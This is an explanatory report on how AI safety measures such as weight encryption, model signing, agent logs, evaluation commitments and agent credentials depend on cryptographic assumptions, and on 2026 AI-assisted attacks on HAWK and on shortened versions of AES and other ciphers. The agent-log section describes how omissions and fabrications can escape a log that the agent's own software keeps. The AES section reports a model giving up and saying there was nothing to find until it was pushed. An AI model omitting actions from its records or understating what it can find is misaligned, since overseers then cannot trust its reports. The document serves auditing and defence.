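# Cryptographic assumptions behind AI safety measures, and how fragile they are

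## What cryptography promises and how it fails

Cryptography uses mathematics to keep data secret, show who produced it and reveal whether anyone has altered it. Several AI safety measures depend on it. Companies use it to protect a model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run the model. Users can use it to check that a downloaded model is genuine, and chips can use it to prove what software they are running. Proposals for checking compliance with limits on computing power and for marking AI-generated content also rely on it. All these measures assume that certain mathematical problems are impractical for an attacker to solve. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, which gave auditors a reason to re-examine that assumption.

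### The building blocks

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a digest. SHA-256, the most common hash function, produces a 256-bit digest, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single bit of the file gives an unrecognisably different digest, and nobody should be able to find two files with the same digest. A company that releases a model's weights can publish the digest beside the download. After downloading several hundred gigabytes, a user can recompute the digest and compare the 64 characters. A match shows that the file fits the published digest, but the user still has to know who published the digest.

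Symmetric encryption scrambles data with a secret key, and the same key unscrambles it. The standard cipher is AES, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopted in 2001. An AI company might encrypt a saved copy of a model with a 256-bit AES key, so that someone who steals the disk can't use the model without the key.

Both ends need the same key, but two computers that have never been in contact don't share one yet. Key exchange lets them create it. Each side picks a secret number, sends the other a public value computed from it, and combines its own secret with the value it receives to produce the same key. An eavesdropper can see both public values, but has to solve a hard mathematical problem to compute the key from them. When a customer opens a chatbot, their phone and the company's server do this before the first message, then encrypt the conversation with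 a symmetric cipher.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps the private key, which produces signatures, and shares the public key, which can only check them. The servers that run a model can refuse any software update that lacks a valid signature from the company's release team. In practice, the signer hashes the update and signs the resulting digest, so the signature is no more secure than the hash function.

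A public key is just a number, and users rely on certificate chains to learn whose it is. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain name. Browser makers build in a small set of root keys. The holders of those keys sign certificates for intermediate authorities, which sign the "leaf" certificates of individual sites. A browser connecting to an AI company's website follows the signatures up from the leaf until it reaches a root it trusts. Hardware similarly has a root of trust, a key often fixed in the chip, from which trust in every other key derives. A compromise higher in the chain does more damage. Garrett (2026) points out in *What do we do with keys?* that whoever compromises an intermediate can sign certificates for any domain, while a compromised leaf allows impersonation only of the sites it names.

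### Assumptions and security levels

RSA, the oldest public-key scheme still in wide use, works because anyone can multiply two large prime numbers but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover them from the product. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different one-way step, adding a point on a curve to itself an enormous number of times. A computer can do this quickly, but working out the number of additions from the result is very hard. P-256, X25519 and Ed25519, here called the 256-bit elliptic curves, all work this way, as does the larger P-384.

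A cryptographic assumption is the belief that a stated mathematical problem would take any attacker too much computation to solve. *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026) explains that for many public-key schemes, cryptographers can prove that anyone who found a fast attack could use it to solve a well-defined mathematical problem quickly. Nobody has proved that the problem itself is hard, so the scheme's security still depends on an assumption. AES and SHA-256 have no such proof. The case for them is that a great many people have tried to break them and failed.

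So the evidence for an assumption is mostly a record of failed cryptanalysis, the search for ways to defeat a scheme with less work than its designers intended. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that confidence should rest on a system's ability to withstand scrutiny and its designers' ability to respond to new discoveries, rather than on an absence of attacks. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but few cryptographers would dispute the point. The record is limited as evidence because it reflects the effort people have made so far, with the tools they had. SIKE was a candidate in NIST's competition for new standards until researchers broke it completely with an attack that took an hour on a laptop, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

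Cryptographers usually measure how hard a system is to break by its security level, given in bits. NIST defines a system with S bits of security as one that takes roughly 2^S basic operations to break. The security level can be lower than the key length. A 256-bit elliptic curve offers about 128 bits of security, because the number of operations in the best general attack is about the square root of the number of possible keys. RSA needs far longer keys for the same protection. Barker's *Recommendation for Key Management* (2020), the NIST standard on the subject, puts both 3,072-bit RSA and the 256-bit curve P-256 at the 128-bit level, which engineers generally treat as the minimum.

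Because the scale is exponential, losses that look small can have large effects. Suppose an attacker can carry out 2^60 operations a second, a little over a billion billion. Breaking a 128-bit scheme would take 2^128 ÷ 2^60 = 2^68 seconds, or about 9 trillion years. If a new mathematical idea removes 40 bits, the attack needs fewer operations by a factor of 2^40, about 1.1 trillion, and takes 2^88 ÷ 2^60 = 2^28 seconds, or eight and a half years. With ten times the computing power, the attacker would finish in about ten months.

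| Scheme at this level | Original level | Time to break | Level after losing 40 bits | Time to break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA-2048 | 112 bits | 143 million years | 72 bits | 68 minutes |
| P-256, RSA-3072 | 128 bits | 9 trillion years | 88 bits | 8.5 years |
| P-384 | 192 bits | about 10^32 years | 152 bits | about 10^20 years |

A loss that is catastrophic in the top row has no practical importance in the bottom one, so an auditor who hears that someone has "weakened" a scheme needs to know how many bits of security it lost and how many remain. For example, Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model cut the work of recovering a key in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that nobody has deployed, from 2^64 operations to 2^38 at the small 256 size, a factor of 67 million. It also reported that HAWK's larger keys remain impractical to attack.

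The security level is useful for comparing schemes, but it is only a rough guide to what an attack would cost in dollars. One "operation" may be a single addition or a full run of a cipher, and some attacks need more memory than anyone could build.

### What a quantum computer changes

The figures above apply to classical attacks, which run on ordinary computers. A quantum computer manipulates information stored in quantum states, which speeds up some calculations but does little for others. Two algorithms from the 1990s show how this affects cryptography.

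Shor's algorithm finds the length of the cycle in a repeating sequence. Both factoring and the elliptic-curve problem contain such a cycle, and anyone who knows its length can work out the private key with a short calculation. No known classical algorithm finds that length quickly. On a quantum computer, the work grows only as a modest power of the key length. Doubling the length of an RSA key multiplies the work by about eight, compared with many billions for a classical attacker, so longer keys don't solve the problem. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, put the effective security of RSA and elliptic curves against Shor's algorithm at zero. The attack requires a cryptographically relevant quantum computer, meaning one large and reliable enough to run the algorithm on real keys, and existing machines fall well short of that.

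Ciphers and hash functions have no known cycle of this kind, so a quantum attacker has to search. Grover's algorithm speeds up the search, but a quantum attacker still needs about √N steps where a classical one tries N keys. On paper, this halves the security level. AES-128 drops from 128 bits to 64, as Mothukuri and Parizi note, and AES-256 drops from 256 to 128.

AES-128 is stronger against quantum attack than the figure of 64 bits suggests. Grover's steps have to run one after another, so splitting the search among many machines helps far less than it does in a classical attack. A quantum computer that could test a million AES keys a second, which is a generous assumption, would take about 585,000 years to run 2^64 steps. A million such machines working together would cut the time by a factor of only a thousand, to 585 years. Anyone still worried can switch to AES-256, which is an easy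 change. RSA and elliptic curves have no equivalent fix, so the replacement effort concentrates on public-key schemes.

Post-quantum cryptography means public-key schemes designed to resist quantum as well as classical attacks. Two of the US standards, ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures, use lattices. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the hard problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given position. Put another way, the attacker has to solve a large system of linear equations, each with a small random error added. A schoolbook method would solve the system if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient method, classical or quantum, that can handle them.

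To keep keys small, the standards use structured lattices, which have a repeating pattern that can be described compactly. The repetition may also help attackers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, describes unstructured lattices as less efficient but possibly offering fewer avenues for attack. SLH-DSA, a third standard, builds signatures from hash functions alone. It needs the fewest new assumptions of the three, but a signature can be about 50 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for Ed25519.

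Because lattice schemes have had less scrutiny than RSA, many engineers deploy a hybrid, which combines an older scheme with a post-quantum one and is secure as long as either one is. The most common hybrid for web connections pairs X25519 with ML-KEM.

### Broken mathematics and other ways in

In most real break-ins, attackers exploit mistakes programmers made when turning an algorithm into code, rather than flaws in the mathematics. Anthropic distinguishes these coding errors, which Claude had earlier found in several major cryptographic libraries, from flaws in the algorithms themselves. A patch can fix faulty code without replacing the algorithm.

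An attacker with physical access to a chip can recover its key through a side-channel attack, which measures how the chip's power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with the key it is processing. Neural networks have made this easier. Mothukuri and Parizi cite work in which deep-learning models recovered a 128-bit AES key from a single power measurement of a protected implementation. Post-quantum schemes are not immune, since researchers have published similar attacks on an implementation of Kyber, the design that became ML-KEM. Garrett guesses that extracting a private key from a TPM, the security chip in many computers, costs a few tens of thousands of dollars at most. Garrett reasonably concludes that as long as breaking P-256 costs more than that, a P-256 key inside the chip may well be safer than a stronger key stored on a disk.

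An attacker can also steal the key, for example by bribing an employee or breaking into the server that holds it. The owner can then revoke that key and issue a new one under the same algorithm.

Unlike the other three failures, a mathematical break exposes every key of the affected type, at every company, and issuing new keys of that type doesn't help. An attacker who can compute a private key from the public one never has to touch the owner's systems, so the theft won't appear in any access log. An audit of a safety measure has to cover all four kinds of failure, but only a mathematical break can disable many unrelated measures in the same week. A better algorithm doesn't prevent the other three, so a company that moves to ML-DSA but leaves its signing key on a badly protected server has gained very little.

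### Secrecy reaches back, authenticity mostly forward

When a key exchange fails, an attacker can decrypt previously recorded traffic as well as future traffic. Anyone who can tap a connection can therefore store the encrypted traffic and wait for a way to read it, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". Collecting the traffic requires storage and a position on the network, but no ability to break the encryption at the time. Mothukuri and Parizi describe two incidents in which traffic went through the wrong network. In June 2019, a routing error at a Swiss data centre sent traffic for large European mobile networks through China Telecom for more than two hours. In April 2020, the Russian operator Rostelecom drew in traffic meant for Google, Amazon and others for about an hour. Both incidents may have been accidents, and neither proves that anyone kept a copy, but they show that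 the opportunity exists.

Upgrading to new algorithms does not protect traffic that someone has already recorded. Hurst observes that both ends of a connection can move to new algorithms next year, "but whoever recorded today's traffic will still have their copy." Suppose a company sent a model's weights between two data centres in 2025, using X25519 to agree on the key. If someone recorded the transfer, the weights stay secret only as long as X25519 remains unbroken.

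Modern connections create new secrets for each session and then delete them, so that a thief who steals the server's long-term key cannot read old recordings. This common safeguard fails against an attacker who has broken the mathematics underlying the key exchange, because the recording contains the exchange's public values and the attacker needs nothing else to read it.

With signatures, by contrast, an attacker who learns to forge them in 2030 cannot go back and trick a server into accepting a false update in 2026. From the day of the break, the attacker can impersonate servers and sign malicious software that machines will install. Old signatures also lose some of their value as evidence, because a forger can backdate a document. A log of training runs that an inspector may want to check years later therefore needs independent proof of when each entry was written.

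Leaving signatures until last would still be a mistake, because a forged update can copy out the weights that the encryption protects. Replacing signatures also takes longer to improve security. A connection is safer as soon as it moves to a post-quantum key exchange, but authentication "is secure only once you don't have *any* vulnerable anchors" (Valsorda, 2026, *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*). A server that trusts both a new root key and an old, breakable one will accept whatever an attacker forges under the old one.

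### The four failure cases

An auditor can ask what would happen to a given safety measure if a particular assumption failed, even though nobody can say which assumption will fail next. The later sections apply the same four tests to every measure they discuss. In these tests, "fail" means that an attack has come within the means of someone with a reason to use it.

In the first case, the 256-bit elliptic curves fail while RSA and P-384 remain secure. We separate this case from a general collapse because in December 2026 the US National Security Agency issued an advisory urging an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography. Valsorda infers from the algorithms listed in the advisory that the 256-bit curves are "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst is less sure, since the agency's earlier guidance already preferred P-384 and RSA with long keys. The advisory's public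 wording does not settle which interpretation is right, but the test is worth running either way.

In the second case, all RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography fails. A cryptographically relevant quantum computer would cause this, and so would a sufficiently general classical attack.

The third case is the failure of the lattice schemes. In November 2026, Anthropic published a new quantum attack on some structured-lattice problems. CIRG judges that the attack would take vastly more computation against ML-KEM and ML-DSA than the best earlier attacks, which are themselves far from feasible. The group expects the attack to improve, but leaves open whether improvements will reduce the computation actually needed to break the standards.

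The fourth case is the failure of a cipher or a hash function. This looks the least likely for AES and SHA-256, but it would do the widest damage because nearly everything else uses them.

To see how the tests work, suppose an ordinary connection between a customer and an AI company's server uses the hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM to agree on a key, a chain of P-256 certificates to identify the server, and AES to encrypt the conversation.

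| Failure case | What falls | What still stands | Effect on the connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curves fail | P-256, X25519, Ed25519 | P-384, RSA, lattice schemes, ciphers, hashes | ML-KEM keeps recorded traffic secret; an attacker can impersonate the server |
| All RSA and elliptic curves fail | The above, plus P-384 and RSA | Lattice schemes, hash-based signatures, ciphers, hashes | As above, and changing to P-384 or RSA certificates no longer helps |
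| Lattice schemes fail | ML-KEM, ML-DSA | RSA, elliptic curves, hash-based signatures, ciphers, hashes | X25519 keeps the traffic secret; the certificates still work |
| A cipher or hash function fails | AES or SHA-256, and whatever uses it | The public-key problems themselves | If AES fails, an attacker can read recorded traffic; if the hash fails, an attacker may be able to forge certificates |

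Each test covers a single failure, but someone who keeps a recording of an encrypted conversation can wait until both parts of the hybrid are broken. If a quantum computer breaks X25519 in 2035 and a mathematician breaks ML-KEM in 2040, a conversation recorded today under the hybrid becomes readable in 2040.

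## Listing the safety measures that rest on cryptography

An auditor can apply the four failure cases only to listed measures, and there is little time to make the list. Anthropic says that it and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now. A team working at that speed will probably overlook any dependency that nobody wrote down. The National Security Agency (NSA) also lists an inventory as its first recommended step, in a December 2026 release that Design And Reuse republished as *NSA Advises Immediate Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography to Protect National Security Systems*.

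### What to record for each measure

The inventory needs one row per measure and seven columns: the safety claim, the cryptographic property it needs, the algorithm and key size, where the key is stored, whether anyone can change it after deployment, how long the protection must last, and what remains if it fails.

The claim comes first because the other fields depend on its exact wording. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives "our agent is safe" as an example of a claim nobody can check. A checkable claim names a policy, the actions and dates it covers, the records that would settle it, who writes those records, and a rule for deciding. "A person approved every attachment the agent emailed outside the firm in March" is much closer to that standard.

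Most measures need secrecy or authenticity. A few need indistinguishability from random, meaning nobody without the key can tell a keyed output from coin flips. Some watermarks for AI-generated text depend on this, because the mark must not visibly change the writing.

The algorithm field should list every algorithm the measure uses, since an attacker will choose the weakest. Suppliers don't always say what they use. OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026), a memo from the White House budget office, encourages federal agencies to treat any public-key algorithm as quantum-vulnerable unless they definitely know otherwise. That is a sensible default for an AI company too.

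Whether a key can be replaced in the field depends largely on where it is stored. An engineer can replace a key on a server in an afternoon, but a key burned into a chip may last as long as the chip. The NSA warns in its release that firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be impossible to update after purchase. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency's advisory stressed replaceability as much as strength. The auditor should ask separately whether the key and the algorithm can be replaced, because a device may accept a new P-256 key but lack the code or memory to check an ML-DSA signature.

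The last two fields help to decide what to replace first. A login token may need protection for an hour, while a model's weights may need it for years. It is acceptable to enter "nothing" for what remains after a failure, and doing so is useful because it identifies the measures that have no other protection.

The table lists the property and the type of cryptographic tool for each of five measures, which later sections examine individually. One of the tools, a zero-knowledge proof, lets someone prove a statement without revealing the data behind it.

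| Measure | Property it needs | Type of primitive |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting model weights | Secrecy | Symmetric encryption, key exchange |
| Model signing | Authenticity | Hash functions, digital signatures |
| Attestation | Authenticity | Digital signatures, hash functions |
| Compute verification | Authenticity; secrecy for the developer's private details | Digital signatures, hash commitments, zero-knowledge proofs |
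| Content marking | Authenticity for signed labels; indistinguishability from random for some watermarks | Digital signatures, keyed pseudorandom functions |

### What a cryptographic bill of materials misses

An auditor can take much of the technical detail from a cryptographic bill of materials (CBOM), a machine-readable list of the cryptography in a piece of software or hardware. OWASP CycloneDX's *Authoritative Guide to CBOM* describes a format that covers algorithms, protocols, certificates, keys and related items. The format can record the exact variant, such as "AES-128-GCM", because "AES" alone does not fix the security level. It also distinguishes the algorithms a library *implements* from those an application *uses*, so an auditor can skip the dozens that a general-purpose library may contain but the application never calls.

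A valid CBOM can be nearly empty because, as *Cryptoscope* (2025) notes, the format neither requires nor defines completeness. An executive order in the Federal Register (2026) gives CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, until 19 March 2027 to publish the minimum elements a CBOM should contain.

Scanning tools also miss some uses of cryptography. Näther and Hirsch (2026), in *Hidden Ciphers and Where to Find Them*, built a test collection with 197 known uses, and their scanner found 130 of them, or 66%. The figure rises to 84% after adjusting for differences in counting, because the scanner reported some ciphers once where the answer key counted every call. Of the 70 uses written in the Go programming language, their scanner found 62 and an existing tool, CBOMkit, found 38. This ranking deserves some caution because Näther and Hirsch wrote both the test and the winning tool. Their scanner misses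 some uses because it can't identify an algorithm that a program selects while running, and it does not cover vendors' proprietary configuration formats.

Cryptography is also used in places that a source-code scanner never reads. *Advancing Cryptographic Transparency* (Hess, 2025) lists services and hardware alongside code, configuration and certificates. A key that a manufacturer fixed in firmware won't appear in the buyer's source files, and neither will the certificates on a cloud provider's internal servers. A network scan shows which certificate a supplier's public server presents, but not what the supplier uses behind it. The auditor has to ask the supplier for that information, and the NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* page lists a sheet of post-quantum questions for vendors.

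Even a complete CBOM would not record why each item matters. When Näther and Hirsch scanned ten working services, their tool processed 57,610 files in under six minutes and found 370 items, 52 of which were candidates for post-quantum replacement. Only about 30% of the weaknesses it flagged called for action. Many of the others were hash functions used to label files or cache entries, not for security. *Architecture-Derived CBOMs for Cryptographic Migration* (2026) also criticises CBOMs for recording cryptography largely in isolation from a system's design. Someone who knows the system has to add the safety claim and the fallback by hand.

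### Logs of what AI agents did

A company that lets AI agents send email or change code usually wants a record that nobody can edit without being detected. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao notes that the Act does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

Most tamper-evident logs use a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that runs on a separate machine and controls whether an agent may use a tool. Each row of its log contains a SHA-256 digest computed from the previous row's digest, a sequence number and the row's own content. If someone edits row 500, its digest changes and no longer matches the value stored in row 501. Someone who controls the whole database could recompute the digest in every later row, so the operator has to store the latest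 digest somewhere the operator can't overwrite it. *NovaFabric* (2026) adds a signature and a timestamp from a trusted service to the record of each agent session.

Large logs often use a Merkle tree, which hashes entries in pairs, then hashes those digests in pairs, and so on until one digest covers the whole log. To prove that the log contains an entry, the operator supplies only the digests along the entry's path to the top. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which the proof for a log of 80 million events is only 3 kilobytes.

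None of these methods can detect an action that was never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a similar system, explicitly does not aim for completeness. Zhao proves, under a simple model, that if the agent's operator writes the log and leaves out a violation, the remaining entries look exactly as they would if the violation had never happened, and every signature still verifies. Zhao also cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications, in which a hash chain kept by the agent's own software caught none of them and a log kept outside that software caught all 28. A company that wants to claim that its log is complete therefore needs a second record from another source, such as the mail gateway that delivers the agent's messages.

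Here is a complete inventory row for an invented company that keeps a log like the one in *aiAuthZ*. Every hour, the company signs the latest digest and sends it to an outside auditor.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | Nobody has changed or removed a logged action since the auditor received the hourly digest covering it |
| Property | Authenticity; secrecy for the contents of each entry |
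| Algorithm and key size | SHA-256 for the chain; P-256 for signatures; AES-256 for the contents |
| Where the key lives | Signing key in a hardware security module, a device that signs without releasing its key; AES keys in the company's key-management service; the chain itself has no key |
| Changeable in the field? | Signatures: yes, if both the module and the auditor's software support the new algorithm. Hash: yes for new entries; the auditor also needs a new digest of the old entries before SHA-256 fails |
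| How long protection must last | Seven years for authenticity; secrecy for as long as the contents are sensitive, since someone may have copied them |
| What remains if it fails | The digests the auditor already holds, and the mail gateway's own records |

The claim deliberately says nothing about actions the log never received, or about edits made before the hourly digest reached the auditor.

### Commitments to test sets and results

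An evaluator can publish the digest of a file now and the file itself later, so everyone can check that the file hasn't changed. Cryptographers call this a commitment. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) defines the two properties it needs. *Hiding* means that the commitment reveals nothing about the content, and *binding* means that its maker can't later open it to different content.

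A digest hides a short answer poorly if nothing else is hashed with it, because a rival can hash every possible answer and look for a match. In *Foresight Arena* (2026), a contest for AI forecasters, each agent commits to a probability in whole hundredths of a percent. With one question there are only 10,001 possible answers, and a rival could hash them all in well under a second. Each agent therefore adds a secret 32-byte value, called a salt, before hashing, which raises the number of possibilities to more than 2^256. After the deadline, the agent reveals both the forecast and the salt. Benchmark scores are just as easy to guess, and so are short log entries if the operator deletes their contents but keeps unsalted digests.

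A commitment also needs a date that others can trust. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) describes a study in which an AI agent wrote new abilities directly into a model's weights. Digests of the study's test sets, hypotheses and decision rules were recorded in the Bitcoin blockchain before the exam results were gathered, so a sceptic can check the order of events without taking the researchers' word for it. The paper discloses that two rule changes were sealed after the relevant computation had run, though before anyone read its output.

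*Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) used a simpler method, locking each evaluation plan by recording its SHA-256 digest in the project's version history. The digest ties the results to a particular plan, but the researchers control the history that dates it. Anthropic publishes SHA-3-512 digests of software vulnerabilities it has not yet disclosed, and says that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the digest. In each case, the inventory should name who vouches for the date.

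An evaluator can make ten cryptographic commitments and open only the most flattering one. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a template for reporting AI evaluations, sensibly includes questions about unreported tests as well as cryptographic commitments.

### Credentials for agents and people

A service that receives a request from an AI agent needs to know who authorised it. Under a draft internet standard that Zhao describes, an authorization server issues a permission, called a grant, which the agent presents as a token. The service either checks the token's signature or asks the server whether the token is valid.

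In Zhao's invented example, an agent emails documents. For one email, the server had recorded a person's approval of the exact recipient and attachment. For another, the only evidence of approval was a confirmation in the agent's own chat interface. The firm's policy required a grant, and under the draft standard such confirmations "do not by themselves constitute authorization", so the second email broke the policy. A valid signature on a vague grant would have been little better, because it would not show which message the person approved.

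Personhood credentials let people prove that they are human without revealing their identity. An issuer, perhaps a government office, checks each person once and signs a credential. The person's phone can then give a website a zero-knowledge proof that it holds a valid credential, without revealing which one. Many designs also give each person a single pseudonym per site, so that one person can't open many accounts there. The cryptography can't detect whether the owner has sold the credential to someone running a bot.

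### Applying the four failure cases

| Failure case | Agent logs | Hash commitments | Agent and personhood credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256-bit elliptic curves fail | Attackers can forge new signed digests; copies the auditor already holds still expose edits | The digests still bind; dates that rest on P-256 signatures become doubtful | Attackers can forge tokens signed with P-256 or Ed25519 |
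| All RSA and elliptic curves fail | As above, and timestamps signed with RSA or P-384 become forgeable | The digests still bind; dates recorded in Bitcoin blocks survive | Attackers can forge every token or personhood credential signed with these schemes |
| Lattice schemes fail | No effect unless the log uses ML-DSA | No effect unless the date relies on ML-DSA | No effect unless the issuer uses a lattice scheme |
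| A cipher or hash function fails | Hash: the operator may be able to swap entries. Cipher: outsiders can read the contents | Hash: an evaluator may be able to open one digest to two different files | Hash: an attacker may be able to move a valid signature to a different token |

The damage from a broken hash function depends on who wants to cheat. For SHA-256, finding any two files with the same digest takes about 2^128 operations, while finding a second file to match an existing digest takes about 2^256. An outsider who wants to alter an honest company's log has to match an existing digest. A dishonest evaluator can prepare both files before committing and needs only a matching pair, so commitments are likely to fail first. A commitment reliably dated before the break can still be trusted, because the evaluator could not have prepared a matching pair at the time.

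Bitcoin timestamps would survive a break of elliptic-curve cryptography because the order of the blocks depends on SHA-256. Bitcoin payments use signatures based on a 256-bit elliptic curve, so an attacker could steal coins but would still struggle to rewrite old blocks. *Foresight Arena* is more exposed because its agents submit forecasts from blockchain accounts that rely on the same kind of signature, so an attacker could submit a forecast in a rival's name.

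A forged agent token would pass the receiving service's signature check, and only the authorization server's records would show that the server never issued the grant. Services that check each token with the server avoid this problem, as long as an attacker can't impersonate the server. Agent tokens usually expire quickly and their signing keys are stored in software, so a company can replace them fairly fast. OMB tells agencies to configure their systems to issue and check tokens with post-quantum signatures.

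Personhood credentials would take longer to replace, because the issuer might have to re-enrol millions of people. BBS, a leading scheme, uses a specialised curve outside the P-256 family, but its keys are about the same size, so an auditor shouldn't assume it would survive an attack on that family. A break would let attackers forge credentials for people who don't exist. It would not reveal which BBS user had visited which site, because that part of the scheme's privacy doesn't rely on a problem being hard to compute. Other schemes may lack this protection, so the inventory should record secrecy and authenticity separately.

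### Safety work that does not rest on cryptography directly

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, testing its behaviour and studying its internal workings (interpretability) do not depend on any computational problem staying hard for attackers. A model would behave the same even if every cipher were broken. However, some proofs about the limits of auditing and filtering assume that certain computational problems are hard, and their conclusions would lose support if those assumptions failed.

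Test results also apply only to the model that the evaluators tested, and the public has to trust that the company deployed the same one. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* gives the example of an insurance company that passes an audit with a private model and could then switch to another. If the company publishes a commitment to the audited model, it can attach a zero-knowledge proof to each answer showing that the committed model produced it. Matching weights are not enough for agents, so Zhao would also compare the tool definitions, approval steps and execution policies in use with those the company documented.

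Behavioural tests may also need secrecy. An evaluator who sends private questions through a company's ordinary interface reveals them to the company, which might train on them, deliberately or by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes running the questions and the model together inside protected hardware, so that neither side sees the other's secrets. An auditor should give an evaluation run this way its own row in the inventory, listing the keys that protect the hardware.

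## What AI systems have done to cryptography so far

An auditor needs to know whether each algorithm in an inventory is still as strong as its designers thought. In 2026, AI systems lowered the estimated strength of several schemes and raised confidence in a few others. Machine learning had helped attackers earlier, but more narrowly. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) distinguishes the older work, in which researchers trained a neural network on samples of encrypted data, from the newer kind, in which a large language model searches the algorithm itself for flaws. The results below are of the newer kind.

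### HAWK

HAWK was a candidate in NIST's search for additional post-quantum signature schemes. Its signatures were just 555 bytes long, and it could sign quickly using only whole-number arithmetic. In May 2026, it was the only lattice-based scheme among the nine that NIST picked for the third round of review. Ten weeks later, *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) presented an attack that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model had largely found.

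Anthropic says the attack on HAWK took about 60 hours of work and roughly $100,000 in model usage. The person running the model knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert, and mostly did project management. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without finding the flaw, although the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The cryptographer Matthew Green thinks this is the worrying part. He explains in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results* (2026) that the model applied tools specialists already had, but more thoroughly than anyone before it.

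| Parameter set | Purpose | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after | Bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Practice target for attackers | 2^74 | 2^52 | 22 |
| HAWK-512 | Real use | 2^150 | 2^108 | 42 |
| HAWK-1024 | Real use | 2^288 | 2^182 | 106 |

These figures count logic gates, the smallest steps a processor takes. For HAWK-256 they cover one run of the step that needs the most computation, and for the other two they cover the whole attack. Anthropic's announcement used a coarser measure for HAWK-256, so it reported a fall from 2^64 to 2^38. The paper gives the starting point under that measure as 2^62. An auditor comparing two reports of the same attack should check the unit before concluding that they disagree.

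The "after" figures are also upper limits. Straznickas and Weis estimate about 2^81 for HAWK-512 and a little under 2^147 for HAWK-1024 using a less rigorous method that the HAWK designers also used. For HAWK-512, an attacker who could process 2^60 gates a second would need about 9 million years at 2^108, but only about three weeks at 2^81. Neither estimate counts moving data in and out of memory, so a real attack would take more work. Straznickas and Weis did not attempt an attack on HAWK-512.

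The result was easy to check because the attack can be run. Straznickas and Weis recovered keys for two HAWK-256 public keys, in a few hours each on a single server, and HAWK's official software accepted signatures made with the recovered keys. Anthropic had sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. According to Saarinen's timeline, the designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after publication, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* page records the withdrawal. The designers could have restored the lost strength by doubling the key size, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency. No system in use had to change. The attack does not work against Falcon, a related scheme that NIST is standardising.

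*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a team separate from Anthropic's also attacked HAWK, using GPT-5.6 and a different mathematical method.

A few weeks earlier, AI had helped to defend the same scheme. In June, four researchers proposed a much more damaging attack on HAWK. The computation it required would have grown so slowly with key length that longer keys could not have protected the scheme, but the attack depended on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen built it in two days with help from two commercial models and found that one assumption looked wrong. The attack succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials at the smallest size and in none of 51 at the next size up. The second result is weak evidence, since 51 trials at the earlier rate would probably have produced no successes anyway. Stronger evidence comes from a quantity closely tied to the number of attempts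 needed, which rose from 242 to 87,330 when the size doubled. Cong Ling, one of the four researchers, accepted that the assumption was invalid and wrote after Anthropic's announcement that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". That is a fair description of what happened to HAWK, but the evidence on older and better-studied schemes is more mixed.

### Shortened versions of AES and other ciphers

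AES-128 scrambles each block of data in ten rounds. Cryptanalysts can't break all ten, so they attack shortened versions to see how much margin remains. Mythos Preview made the best attack of its type on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, a gain of about eight to ten bits. The work cost roughly $100,000.

The full cipher is no weaker in practice. Green estimates that the improved attack takes 2^89 cipher operations, and the attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages under the same key. At 2^60 encryptions a second, that step alone would take about 1.1 million years. Since nobody can run the attack, Green is not sure the speedup is real outside the written analysis.

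The model found the attack in about a week, and two Anthropic researchers then spent nearly a month checking that it was correct. Green calls verification the new bottleneck, because models are even better at producing plausible results than correct ones. Verification slows defenders who want to publish reliable findings, but it probably matters less to an attacker, who can try the attack on a real key.

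According to Anthropic's account of the AES work, Claude gave up in its first runs, reporting that it had found nothing because there was nothing easy to find. A researcher sent a few short messages telling it to look for something new and harder, and it eventually did. So a company that asks a model to attack its signing scheme and gets no result has learned little unless it pushed the model hard.

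Anthropic reported two larger improvements, against ciphers that have had less attention.

| Cipher | Rounds attacked | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEA, a standard for low-power devices | 13 of 24 | 2^98 pairs of messages, 2^86 work | Under 2^30 messages, under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128 | 6 of 32 | More than 2^70 pairs of messages, 2^90 decryptions | Practical recovery of the key |

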